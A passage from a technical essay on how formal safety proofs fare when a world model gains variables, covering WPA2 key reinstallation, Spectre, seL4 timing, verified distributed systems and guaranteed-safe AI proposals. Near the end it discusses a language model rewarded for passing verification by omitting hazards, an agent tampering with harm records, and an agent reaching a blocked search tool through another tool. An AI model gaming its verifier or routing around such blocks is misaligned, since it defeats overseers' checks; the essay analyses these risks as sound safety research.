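| Infusion pump, three lines | 19,435 | 1.227 s | 6,248 | 457.8 s |

Finding what a design tolerates was quick in all of these cases, while repairing the design could take far longer. The larger voting machine has only 57 states in the redesign problem, but Fortis has to choose among 41 events that the new design might observe or control.

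These deviations must use events already in the model. Zhang leaves unknown events and the probability of each deviation out of scope. The analysis can therefore cover a nurse who presses familiar keys in an unexpected order, but it can't represent a new key. Similarly, the 112 possible additions to the suitcase include every way a toggle might misbehave, but they don't include a kick.

### What checking costs

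Ji's complexity results help explain why an old invariant is worth keeping. In his finite models, checking whether a given transition follows the laws takes polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Proving safety from scratch requires settling the harder, PSPACE-complete question of whether any sequence of actions, however long, reaches a bad state.

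Testing a proposed invariant lies between the two in difficulty. If the invariant fails consecution, a single transition proves the failure, and a program can check that transition quickly. Finding the transition may still be hard, but the search never has to follow a long run. This advantage disappears if the invariant is enormous, which can happen.

Ji also timed a solver on models of the software around an AI agent. In one family of models, the agent has to load a set of tools, use them in a fixed order and unload them. The solver had 1,200 seconds to either follow a given sequence of actions or find one.

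| Tools | Following a given sequence (median) | Finding a plan (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 9.4 s | 195 s |
| 128 | 112 s | No answer within 1,200 s |
| 256 | Out of memory | Out of memory |

These figures are for execution and planning. Ji didn't time how long it takes to re-verify a safety property after a change, so the figures indicate how such models scale but not how much time reusing an old proof would save.

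Another of Ji's experiments comes closer to a safety proof, because the correct answer is that no plan exists. It asks the solver to give each job its own workspace when there is one workspace too few. With ten jobs, the solver took a median of 135 seconds to conclude that this is impossible, and with 12 or more it ran out of time. This may be partly because Ji required more steps than the model allows even without the goal. Still, a good invariant can save time here. The number of assigned jobs never exceeds the number of workspaces, whatever order the agent works in, so counting the jobs and workspaces is enough to show that no plan exists.

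A separate program confirmed all 140 executions that the solver found, which together contained 12,756 transitions. Ji had no independent certificate for 12 of the cases in which the solver reported that no plan existed, all from a task about choosing compatible services. A safety result is also a claim that no run of a certain kind exists. If a verifier reports only "safe" and discards the invariant, the next engineer to extend the model has nothing to re-check.

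## Verified systems whose models later gained a variable

The difficulties in the suitcase example have also arisen in verified systems in use, which have many more variables. Four well-documented cases involve a Wi-Fi protocol, a body of cryptographic code, an operating-system kernel and a group of distributed systems. They were chosen because something went wrong or a guarantee covered less than people needed, so they can't be used to estimate how often verified systems fail.

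### The Wi-Fi handshake

The WPA2 protocol protects traffic on Wi-Fi networks. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, called the four-way handshake. Each side contributes a fresh random number, and both combine these numbers with a secret they already share to compute the same session key. The access point also sends a group key, which protects broadcasts to all its clients.

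In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005), He, Sundararajan and colleagues published a formal proof for the standard behind WPA2. They proved each part of the protocol correct separately, then combined the results to show, among other things, that the two sides authenticate each other and that the session key stays confidential.

The model left out what happens to the key afterwards. Under the standard, a device that has derived a key must install it before it can encrypt with it. Each encrypted message also uses a nonce, a number that should never be used twice with the same key, because reuse can let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic. Installing a key sets the nonce to its starting value, and each later message increases it.

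Write $k$ for the installed key and $n$ for the nonce. In a simplified model, the two relevant actions are

$$\text{install } K:\ \ k' = K,\ n' = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{send}:\ \ k' = k,\ n' = n+1,$$

where each message uses the pair $(k, n')$. The safety property is that no two messages use the same pair. A natural invariant is that every message sent so far with the key $k$ used a nonce of at most $n$. Sending preserves this, and so does installing a key that nobody has used. Installing the current key again does not, because $n$ returns to 0 and the next message repeats the pair $(K, 1)$.

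Under the standard, an access point that receives no confirmation sends the third handshake message again. A client that has already installed the key then reinstalls it, which resets the key's packet counter. This can happen by accident when radio noise blocks the confirmation. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published key reinstallation attacks, which cause these resets deliberately.

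"Key Reinstallation Attacks: Forcing Nonce Reuse in WPA2" states that the attacks don't violate the properties proved earlier for WPA2's four-way handshake. They don't reveal the session key or let anyone impersonate either side during the handshake. The earlier proofs didn't model when a device installs the key.

That is correct about the theorems, but the 2005 model, besides missing some variables, also misdescribed one that it had. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) point out in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* that the model included an invariant that the group key's sequence number only increases, which is false for devices that follow the standard.

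The table compares the 2005 model with the one that Cremers and colleagues built.

| Part of the protocol | 2005 model | 2020 model |
|---|---|---|
| Order of messages | One straight sequence | Repeats and timeouts, as in the standard |
| Counters | Only the group key's sequence number | Handshake counters and encryption nonces |
| Encryption | No explicit treatment of its properties | Reusing a nonce gives the attacker the key |
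| Sleep mode, which saves a client's battery | Left out | Included, and can run alongside a handshake |

Any one of the first three simplifications is enough to hide the original attacks, so adding a variable for the nonce would not have exposed them if the client still received each message only once.

Engineers also struggled to repair the protocol without a model. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures and argued informally that they would work, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. A year later, their paper *Release the Kraken* showed how to bypass the official countermeasure. They also observed that the handshake and the encryption each had proofs, and that the failure came from how the two interact. Unlike McCarthy's two river crossings, the handshake and the encryption share variables: the key and its nonce.

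Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs of claims about security protocols and for counterexamples to those claims. Their model has seven kinds of state machine, any number of devices and sessions, and an attacker who controls the network. Messages can wait in a queue, and the key may change while they wait. The sender encrypts each message with whatever key is installed when the message leaves.

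The 2020 model makes the attacker stronger than a real one. It assumes that encrypting two different messages with the same key and nonce reveals the key, whereas in practice such reuse often reveals less. Without the countermeasures, session-key secrecy therefore fails in the model, even though the real attacks leave the key secret. This pessimistic rule means that the harm from nonce reuse, which the old specification didn't mention, now violates its key secrecy property.

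Two countermeasures were enough for Cremers and colleagues to prove all the properties they considered: secrecy of the shared secret, the session key and the group keys, and authentication in the handshake. The first forbids a client to reset the nonce of an installed key. The second makes a client delete the group key before it enters sleep mode. This mainly addresses replayed group messages, which they neither found in their model nor proved impossible.

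The 2020 proof is a new proof rather than a repair of the old one. It has about 70 lemmas, and Tamarin proves all but three without manual guidance, in around two hours on an eight-core machine. Most lemmas take a few seconds, and nearly all the time goes on two that involve the variable the 2005 model omitted. These two state that neither the client nor the access point reuses a nonce when encrypting.

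This model has since turned out to be incomplete too. In *Framing Frames*, Schepers, Ranganathan and Vanhoef showed that access points could leak queued data unencrypted, or encrypted with the wrong key. They attribute this to the standard's lack of explicit guidance on protecting queued data. The 2020 model has a queue but doesn't cover what happens to waiting data when a device deletes the key meant for it. Its theorems concern keys and authentication, not the confidentiality of users' data, so this discovery doesn't contradict them either.

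In the earlier classification, the nonce is a new variable, and reinstallation gives an old action a new effect on it. Neither addition can change an old variable. Secrecy fails because another rule lets the attacker learn a key from a repeated nonce. That rule is a new action that affects something in the old property. The main countermeasure is a blocking law, which Cremers and colleagues modelled as a check that the key being installed differs from the one already there.

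### Cryptographic code on a processor that guesses

An attacker can sometimes learn a secret key by measuring how long a program takes to use it. Programmers defend against this by writing constant-time code, in which the secret never affects which branches the program takes or which memory addresses it accesses. The running time may still depend on public information, such as the length of a message.

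Let $\mathrm{leak}(s)$ be the sequence of branches and addresses when the program starts in state $s$, and write $s_1 \sim s_2$ if two starting states differ only in their secrets. The program is constant-time if

$$s_1 \sim s_2 \ \Longrightarrow\ \mathrm{leak}(s_1) = \mathrm{leak}(s_2).$$

The constant-time property compares two runs of a program, whereas a safety property concerns one run at a time. In *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations*, Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2016) therefore check a combined program that runs two copies of the original together. A bad state is one in which the copies leak different information, so the verifier can use ordinary methods for safety properties.

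Such proofs assumed that a processor executes instructions in the order the program prescribes. Modern processors save time by guessing which way a branch will go and executing the instructions that would follow. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded instructions may already have changed which data is in the cache, a small, fast memory whose contents affect later timings. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in January 2018, exploit these changes to the cache.

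Suppose a program checks that an index is within a table before reading the entry. In the sequential model, the program never reads past the end of the table, but in a model with speculation it can do so temporarily, and the value it reads may be secret. If the next memory address the program accesses depends on that value, the secret affects what leaks, even though the program passes every check in the sequential model.

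Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020), in *Constant-Time Foundations for the New Spectre Era*, extended the definition. They didn't model how any particular processor makes its guesses. Instead, they let the attacker make them, which covers every method of guessing. If $d$ is the attacker's sequence of choices, the program is speculatively constant-time if

$$s_1 \sim s_2 \ \Longrightarrow\ \mathrm{leak}(s_1, d) = \mathrm{leak}(s_2, d) \quad \text{for every } d.$$

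Constant-time is the special case of speculative constant-time in which every guess the processor makes is right. Speculative constant-time is strictly stronger, because some constant-time programs fail it. A tool called Pitchfork found violations of it in code from the widely used libraries OpenSSL and libsodium.

Here, a new proof isn't always enough, because some of the code has to change. Programmers can insert instructions that stop the processor from running ahead, but these slow the program down. A faster method keeps a flag that records whether the program is on a wrongly guessed path, and replaces sensitive values with a harmless constant when it is. The flag works like the history variable in the suitcase example, except that it exists in the running program and not only in the proof.

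Shivakumar, Barthe and colleagues (2023), in *Typing High-Speed Cryptography against Spectre v1*, applied this method to a whole experimental library written in Jasmin, a language for verified cryptography. Their type system gives each value separate security levels for normal execution and for execution after a wrong guess. They proved once that every program that passes the type check is speculatively constant-time, so re-verifying a program means running the check on it. The protection slowed Kyber, a key-agreement method designed to resist quantum computers, by less than 1%, and slowed X25519, a common elliptic-curve method, by essentially nothing.

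That model covered wrong guesses at branches, but processors also guess where a procedure will return. In *Protecting Cryptographic Code Against Spectre-RSB*, Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025) added these guesses to the model and aimed to protect code against every known class of Spectre attack. The overhead was below 2% for most of the code and about 5–7% for Kyber. If researchers discover another form of speculation, someone will have to add it to the model and check the code again.

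Adding speculative execution to a sequential processor model allows wrong guesses, which produce runs that the sequential model doesn't have, so trace inclusion fails. Proofs that the code computes the right result still hold, because the processor discards whatever it did after a wrong guess. Proofs of constant-time behaviour don't carry over, because the discarded steps also leak information.

### The seL4 kernel and time

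An operating system's kernel controls which programs can use the processor and which parts of memory they can reach. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the seL4 kernel, about 8,700 lines of C code, does only what an abstract specification allows. This is a refinement proof in which the C code is the detailed model and the specification is the simple one.

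In *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) built on an earlier proof about the seL4 kernel. They proved that a suitably configured kernel prevents information from passing between partitions of a system without permission. The result covers information stored in the parts of the machine that the model describes, such as memory and registers. It explicitly excludes timing channels, in which one program affects how long another program's work takes.

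The model had no variable for elapsed time or the contents of the cache. Two partitions with separate memory may still share a cache. If one fills it, the other has to fetch its data from slower memory, and a program with access to a clock can measure the delay.

Adding time and cache contents to the model does not invalidate the 2009 theorem, provided the hardware works as the proof assumes. Cache contents affect how quickly a program reads a value, but not which value it reads. The theorem also holds for any values user programs compute, including those obtained from a clock.

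The information-flow theorem also requires that what a partition does next depend only on information it is allowed to have. Reading a clock copies the elapsed time into the program's own memory, and that time may depend on another partition's secrets. If programs had no clock or other way to compare durations, time and the cache would resemble a read-only module.

In *Time Protection: The Missing OS Abstraction*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019) designed mechanisms to close these timing channels and built them into a version of seL4. The kernel gives each partition its own share of the larger caches. Partitions must take turns using some hardware, which the kernel resets to a fixed state at each switch. The kernel also waits until a set time to complete the switch, because the time the reset takes could also leak information.

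Proving that this works might seem to require an exact model of how long each instruction takes, which manufacturers rarely publish. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, argue that it doesn't. Let $t$ be the time and $x$ the part of the hardware's state that can affect the next step. The model says only that

$$t' = t + f(x),$$

where $f$ is some fixed but unknown function. Suppose two runs differ only in another partition's secrets. If $t$ and $x$ are the same in both, then $t'$ is the same too, whatever $f$ is. The verifier therefore has to show that the other partition can't influence $x$, but never has to calculate a duration. This is another case of leaving room in a model, since one proof covers every processor whose timing depends only on $x$.

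*Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems* (Sison, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) gives a machine-checked proof of time protection for a generic model of an operating system. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the time protection mechanisms so that verifiers can connect them to seL4's existing information-flow proofs. Neither paper fully proves that seL4's C code provides time protection.

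The processor must also give the kernel a way to reset shared state, and researchers found state on common processors that a kernel can't reset. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2021) added an instruction to an open-source processor core to clear the state that partitions would otherwise share. The instruction makes a premise of the proof true on that core, but a proof that relies on the instruction doesn't cover processors without it.

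The cache contents and the elapsed time are new variables. Programs could already read values, but with the clock added, reading has a new effect on a program's memory. Refinement still holds because the specification already allowed any value the read could return. The information-flow guarantee doesn't cover timing until someone proves that this value can't depend on another partition's secrets.

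### Three distributed systems and their surroundings

A distributed system runs on several computers, which must work together even when some crash or the network loses messages. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. The proofs covered properties such as a group of servers responding to its clients as a single correct server would.

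Fonseca and colleagues reviewed the code and tested the systems, focusing on the specifications and on where verified code meets everything else. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers, returned wrong results to clients or invalidated the guarantees. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered.

In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Faria (2017) objected that an earlier message might mislead readers because it left out where the bugs were. He quoted the study by Fonseca and colleagues, which located them in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to its surroundings. Fonseca and colleagues had searched specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the work.

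MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* give the example of an operating system that sends packets for verified code. If the proof assumes that a packet arrives either intact or not at all, an operating system that delivers half a packet produces a run that the model excludes.

A specification can also be too weak, for example by not requiring a system to carry out each request at most once. Suppose a client asks a server to add 1 to a balance, receives no reply and asks again. A server that adds 2 would satisfy this specification, and the proof would be sound even though the client's balance was wrong.

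These bugs need different repairs. If the shim layer delivers half-packets, an engineer can fix the layer so that the proof's assumption holds, and the proof needs no change. The engineer could instead add half-packets to the model and prove that the protocol handles them, which takes more work but removes the assumption. If the specification is too weak, someone has to strengthen it and prove that the system meets it.

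The study also reported a sharp contrast with unverified systems, in which protocol bugs are common. Jones (2017), replying in the same mailing-list thread, argued that this was the wrong comparison. He wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources, so he thought the verified systems should be compared with ones that engineers had checked by other methods. The absence of protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs achieved their purpose in these three systems, but neither it nor the count of 16 shows whether proof was the best use of the effort.

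Fonseca and colleagues found where the existing models were too narrow but, unlike in the other cases, didn't extend a formal model and redo the proofs. Faults in the shim layer correspond to new actions by the environment, or to new effects of old actions, such as only half of a sent packet arriving. Weak specifications resemble the one for the leaking suitcase. Bugs in the tools fall outside this classification, because adding a variable to the world model can't reveal that the proof checker is unsound.

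## Guaranteed-safe AI when the world model grows

The bugs in the three distributed systems lay outside the protocols that their proofs covered. Dalrymple and colleagues want the proof to cover an AI system's surroundings, because the harm from an AI's output usually happens after someone or something acts on it. They point out that a verifier can only check how outputs relate to inputs unless it has a world model. A world model lets it check how outputs relate to outcomes, but the guarantee then doesn't cover anything the model leaves out.

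### What the definition requires

Under their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce. Developers may use a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, and the same goes for specifications. The definition has three criteria:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
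2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. Besides a proof or a bound on a probability, this can be an estimate that converges as computation increases.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects, of the AI system and of its environment, that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it over-approximates them conservatively.

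A model over-approximates the world if it allows everything that can happen, and perhaps more. This is trace inclusion with the real world in place of the extended model.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that the world model need not be "complete", since the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where people use the system. The suitcase model, for example, can omit the colour. It can even omit the spring if it already allows for the case opening whenever both latches are up. The third criterion therefore requires the modeller to cover effects, which is easier than listing their causes.

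The paper's appendix restates the definition formally. A system consists of a policy $\pi$ (the AI's rule for choosing actions), a world model $m$, a specification $\psi$ and a verifier $V_\psi$, and it qualifies if $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ lies in some permissible set. This version omits the third criterion, which concerns how $m$ relates to the world, because the formula has no term for the world itself. The original suitcase model would therefore qualify whether or not the real suitcase had a spring.

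### Whether an omission matters

No test that takes only a world model and a specification can reliably report whether the model is missing anything relevant. Suppose two manufacturers submit the original suitcase model with the same specification. One fits springs to its cases, and the other only paints them. The model leaves out both the springs and the paint, but only the springs are relevant. The test receives the same input from both manufacturers, so it gives both the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

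An inspector can still use the model to work out which omissions would matter. Of the transitions that could be added to the original suitcase model, only those that open a closed case break the safety property. The inspector would have to examine the real suitcase to find out whether it has one.

A larger model can be used to determine what is relevant to a smaller one. The most ambitious proposal that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss is to prove that the world model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, so that it includes every behaviour physics permits. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough, because safety also depends on starting conditions. Their example is that a molecule's toxicity to humans depends on facts about human cells. Similarly, physics determines how a compressed spring affects a suitcase's lid, but whether this suitcase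 contains a spring is a starting condition.

### What the replies cover

The main objection to guaranteed-safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues raise themselves, is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, even in principle. They reply in part that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, then sufficiently accurate world models are possible.

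A world model that is accurate enough for planning may not be accurate enough for a safety proof. A planner needs accurate predictions only about its own goal, and only along the path it intends to take. For example, an agent that wants both latches up can succeed every time without knowing what happens to the lid. A safety proof has to cover the plan's effects on everything in the specification, including things that don't affect whether the agent succeeds.

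Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every strategy for making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. That is a real advantage, but tests and proofs depend on assumptions in different ways. Someone who tests the actual suitcase by raising both latches will find the spring without ever thinking of springs. Tests also miss failures that nobody happens to trigger, which is a good reason to want proofs as well, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using both.

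Each of their more specific replies handles some kinds of addition. Nobody can model human behaviour precisely, so they suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. The proof then survives any later discovery that stays within the set, such as a blocking law or a new effect that the model already allowed, but it doesn't survive a kick if the set contains only ways of handling latches.

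A more permissive model covers more additions, but fewer actions will pass the verifier. The top level of the guaranteed-safe AI scale for world models uses no world model and instead requires the specification to hold in every possible world. No new fact can overturn such a proof, but it can establish little beyond properties of the AI's own output, such as "the controller never sends the command to raise the second latch", which doesn't rule out a child raising the latch by hand.

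A world model for a narrow application has less to leave out. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Restricting the application limits how many new actions people are likely to introduce, but old actions can still turn out to have effects that the model omits. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware, and they propose extending the proofs to the physical level.

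Developers can also limit how long a guarantee has to last. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification for $n$ steps should satisfy it in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is about 0.90 for 100 steps and 0.37 for 1,000, so short deployments look much safer. But $\varepsilon$ is hard to find. An owner who has raised one latch at a time for 1,000 steps has never seen the model fail, but if there is a spring, the model is certain to fail the first time both latches are up. An omitted law causes errors in particular states, and a policy can lead directly to those states.

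Another reply is to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a backup if the world model proves inaccurate. Simply turning the AI off may be dangerous, for example in a moving car, so the backup needs its own, smaller safety specification and a world model with weaker assumptions.

Monitoring works when it can detect an addition before the addition does harm. In the earlier room example, a sunny window and an oven together add 2.5 degrees a minute, although the model allows only 2. The controller should leave half the old temperature gap, so a monitor that subtracts that half from the new gap will find the excess within a minute, when the gap is at most 4.5 degrees. If harm begins at 6 degrees, the backup has time to act. In the suitcase example there is no such warning, because the first observation that contradicts the model is an open case. An addition that causes harm may also disable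 the backup, as with the two train brakes that shared an air supply.

Finally, developers can verify the system against several world models. If the specification has to hold in all of them, one modeller who suspects a spring is enough to block the certificate. This helps with any addition that at least one model includes or allows. But models built from the same manuals, or trained on the same data, may all omit the same thing. And if the guarantee averages over the models, the one with the spring may have very little effect on the result.

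### Bayesian bounds on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a bound on the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They compare the theories to a committee in which one member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote fails if that member is in the minority. The safest rule is to go by the highest risk any member predicts, but some members are much less credible than others, so the rule should consider only those who are credible enough.

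To apply this, the system gives each theory $i$ a starting probability $P(i)$ and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. It then ranks the theories by their current probability. A theory stays in the credible set $C$ if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for itself and every theory ranked above it. Let $i^*$ be the true theory, and let $r_i(x)$ be the risk of harm that theory $i$ predicts for an action $x$, given everything observed so far. Suppose that $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta P(i^*)$. Then there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that, at all times and for every action $x$,

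$$r_{i^*}(x) \;\le\; \max_{i \in C} r_i(x).$$

The proof works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's probability never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$. Since this exceeds $\alpha$, and the total in the ranking is at most 1, the true theory stays in the credible set. The highest risk in the set is then at least the true risk. The proof requires $P(i^*) > 0$, so the true theory must be among those the system considers.

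Suppose one theory of the suitcase includes a spring and another doesn't, and let $w$ be the probability of the spring. As long as at most one latch is up, both theories predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule leaves $w$ unchanged even after 1,000 uneventful toggles. The average risk of raising both latches therefore stays at $w$. Raising both would settle the question, since $w$ would become 1 if the case opened and 0 if it didn't, but any harm would already be done. Looking inside the lining would settle it safely, but only if the model includes that action.

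The table compares several rules for $w = 0.01$. In the last column, the theory without a spring also includes a worn catch, which lets the case open 2% of the time when both latches go up. If there is a spring, the true risk is 100% in both columns.

| Rule for reporting the risk of raising both latches | Only a spring can open the case | A worn catch can too |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the two theories | 1% | 2.98% |
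| Highest risk in the credible set, with $\alpha = 0.0004$ | 100% | 100% |
| Highest risk in the credible set, with $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0% | 2% |
| Risk under the theory with the largest product of probability and risk | 100% | 2% |
| Any of these rules, if no theory includes a spring | 0% | 2% |

The average risk is a reasonable figure for someone who insures thousands of suitcases, 1% of which have springs, but the risk to the owner of one suitcase is either negligible or certain, depending on whether that suitcase has springs.

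For the credible set to guarantee 95% confidence when the spring is real, $\alpha$ must be below $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$. The second row meets this condition and the third does not. Nobody can check the condition directly, because it depends on the true theory's initial probability, and nobody knows which theory is true.

The fourth rule comes from a separate result for independent observations from a fixed source. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the theory this rule selects gives an upper bound on the true risk, assuming that no two theories predict the same distribution of observations. The suitcase theories violate this assumption until somebody raises both latches, so more data of the same kind doesn't help. With a worn catch, the rule selects the theory without a spring, because $0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.0198$ is more than $0.01 \times 1$.

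A tiny $\alpha$ protects against unlikely theories, but it can also rule out nearly every action. Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulation where an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. Its rewards depend on ten hidden yes-or-no values, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 combinations of these values as equally likely, so 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005.

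The experiment used 10,000 episodes for each setting. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward, while with $\alpha$ close to 1 it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging over the theories. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it permitted actions with a risk of up to 10%, since 25 actions in a row at 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

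The simulation always included the true theory, so it doesn't test what happens when that theory is missing. Bayes' rule can't recover a missing theory, because a theory that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent observations, the probability instead concentrates on the theories statistically closest to the truth. If a suitcase's owner never raises both latches, a theory without a spring fits the data perfectly but is wrong about what happens when both are raised.

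Adding a theory is therefore very different from updating on an observation. Someone has to think of the theory, decide how much probability to give it and take that probability from the other theories. Under the second rule in the table, adding the spring with a probability of 1% raises the reported risk from 0% to 100%, so the earlier certificate no longer holds.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pair of theories about how a system learns of harm. In one, the data show whether harm has occurred, and in the other, they show only whether something has recorded it. The two theories make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so ordinary data can't favour the right one. A small enough $\alpha$ is likely to keep both in the credible set until the recording first fails. If tampering with the record is harmful under the true theory, a cautious system can then avoid tampering,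 but only because somebody included both theories.

The paper lists several open problems. One is to find bounds that need only partial explanations of the evidence, which might remove the requirement for a single theory that is right about everything. Another is that a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

### World models that keep changing

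ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began with the idea of a "gatekeeper" AI. *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“*, a 2024 t3n article about Bengio joining the programme as scientific director, describes a gatekeeper that would combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to check AI agents in areas such as transport and energy. According to the article, such gatekeepers were still hypothetical, and formal verification worked only for fairly small systems.

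By April 2025, nine research teams were due to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project uses probabilistic models to check AI systems that analyse business processes. Another, SAGEflex, aims to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Great Britain's power grid, using AI agents that learn to make local decisions while working together.

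SAGEflex will have to handle a growing world model, because the grid is expected to gain millions of these devices. Each new type of device adds variables, and all the devices affect one another through the supply they share. A proof could allow for new devices by bounding the total change in demand. As with the window and the oven, though, devices that are harmless separately could exceed the bound together, especially if they all respond to the same price at once.

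If the programme achieves its current aim of having fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems, adding a variable and re-running a proof could take little effort, but somebody or something would still have to notice that the variable was missing. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes David Dalrymple, the programme's director, as telling *The Guardian* that the science needed to assume advanced AI systems are reliable is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He considers controlling and mitigating the downsides the next best option.

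Dalrymple and colleagues expect guarantees to take less work over time, because developers could check each new AI system against existing specifications. This saves the most work when the AI changes but the world model doesn't. An agent that learns during deployment may revise its world model continually, and developers may have to recheck the old certificates after each revision.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, February 2026) proposes building verification into the learning process. Delgrange considers the usual practice of training a policy first and verifying it afterwards brittle when environments and goals keep changing. Instead, the agent would update its world model, estimate how far the model can be trusted in each region, and re-check the specification as it learns. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not report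 a working system.

One of Delgrange's examples is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. After training mostly in the main corridor, it finds a shortcut where its world model predicts no collisions. The robot has rarely used the shortcut, so it has never encountered the forklifts there. The verifier should therefore mark the route as uncertified.

This partly solves the problem of omitted variables. A verifier that tracks where the data came from would mark "both latches up" as uncertified because nobody had tried it, even if nobody had thought of a spring. It would be less useful if the missing variable changed later. Suppose the robot has used the main corridor thousands of times, and forklifts start to use it next month. There is plenty of data on the corridor, so the old certificate looks strong until the robot meets a forklift or a sensor detects one.

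Delgrange also discusses replacing a policy only if the new one is provably no worse under every plausible world model. Existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and don't scale to large environments. Recent theoretical work extends the guarantees to deep learning, but Delgrange says it doesn't yet provide practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

For unfamiliar surroundings, the proposal adds a language model that would write a candidate world model as a program. A verifier would check the program against the specification, and the language model would revise the program in response to any counterexamples. The agent would then act, collect new experience and repeat the process. If a corridor is blocked, for example, the language model would revise the specification and write a new program for the verifier to check.

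Delgrange suggests using successful verifications as a reward to train the language model further. This would give the model an incentive to leave the forklifts out of a program, because the program would then be easier to verify. Comparing the program with new experience provides some protection, but only after the agent has entered the region in question. A safer reward would also depend on how well the program predicts observations that the language model hasn't seen, and someone else should control changes to the specification.

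### Agent software that changes its tools

The agent software that Ji models already changes its tools while an agent is working. He compared formal models of three such systems, DeepSeek Harness, Pi and OpenHands, with recordings of what the software did. Each model had to predict the exact result of every operation the software carried out and have no next state for any operation the software rejected.

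The DeepSeek tests involved a plugin that stops an agent from overwriting a file unless the agent has read the current version. Ji's model gives the plugin two variables, `seen` and `fresh`. Both are false when the plugin loads, and reading the file makes them true. If another program changes the file, `fresh` becomes false again. A blocking law forbids the agent from writing to the file unless both are true.

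| Plugin | Latest event | Agent's attempt to change the file |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded | None since loading | Refused |
| Loaded | The agent read the file | Carried out |
| Loaded | Another program changed the file | Refused |
| Loaded | The agent read the file again | Carried out |
| Unloaded | Another program changed the file | Carried out without a new reading |
| Reloaded | None since reloading | Refused |
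| Loaded | The agent read the file | Carried out |

In four recorded sequences, the software carried out 31 of 39 attempted operations and refused 8. The model predicted all 39 outcomes correctly. It also correctly predicted all 24 outcomes in the Pi tests, where the software refused 6 attempts, and all 13 in the OpenHands test, where the software refused 1.

With the plugin loaded, the blocking law supports the safety property that the agent never overwrites a version of the file it hasn't seen. Unloading the plugin restores steps the law had removed, and in the fifth row the agent overwrites text it never read.

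A specification that forbids the agent to write while `fresh` is false could hide this failure. Unloading the plugin removes `fresh` from the model, so the specification refers to a variable that no longer exists just when the protection disappears. A modeller can avoid this by using the permanent part of the model to record what the agent has read, and defining the property over that record. A verifier would then find the run in which someone unloads the plugin. Blocking the unloading action would repair the proof, provided the real software enforces the block.

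In one of the Pi tests, Pi blocked the agent's direct calls to a search tool but allowed another tool to call it on the agent's behalf, so the agent could still search. A verifier that checked only direct calls could have wrongly certified that the agent never searches. In the OpenHands test, by contrast, the added tool only did arithmetic. It met Ji's conditions for an independent module, so loading it left the existing file operations unchanged in the model.

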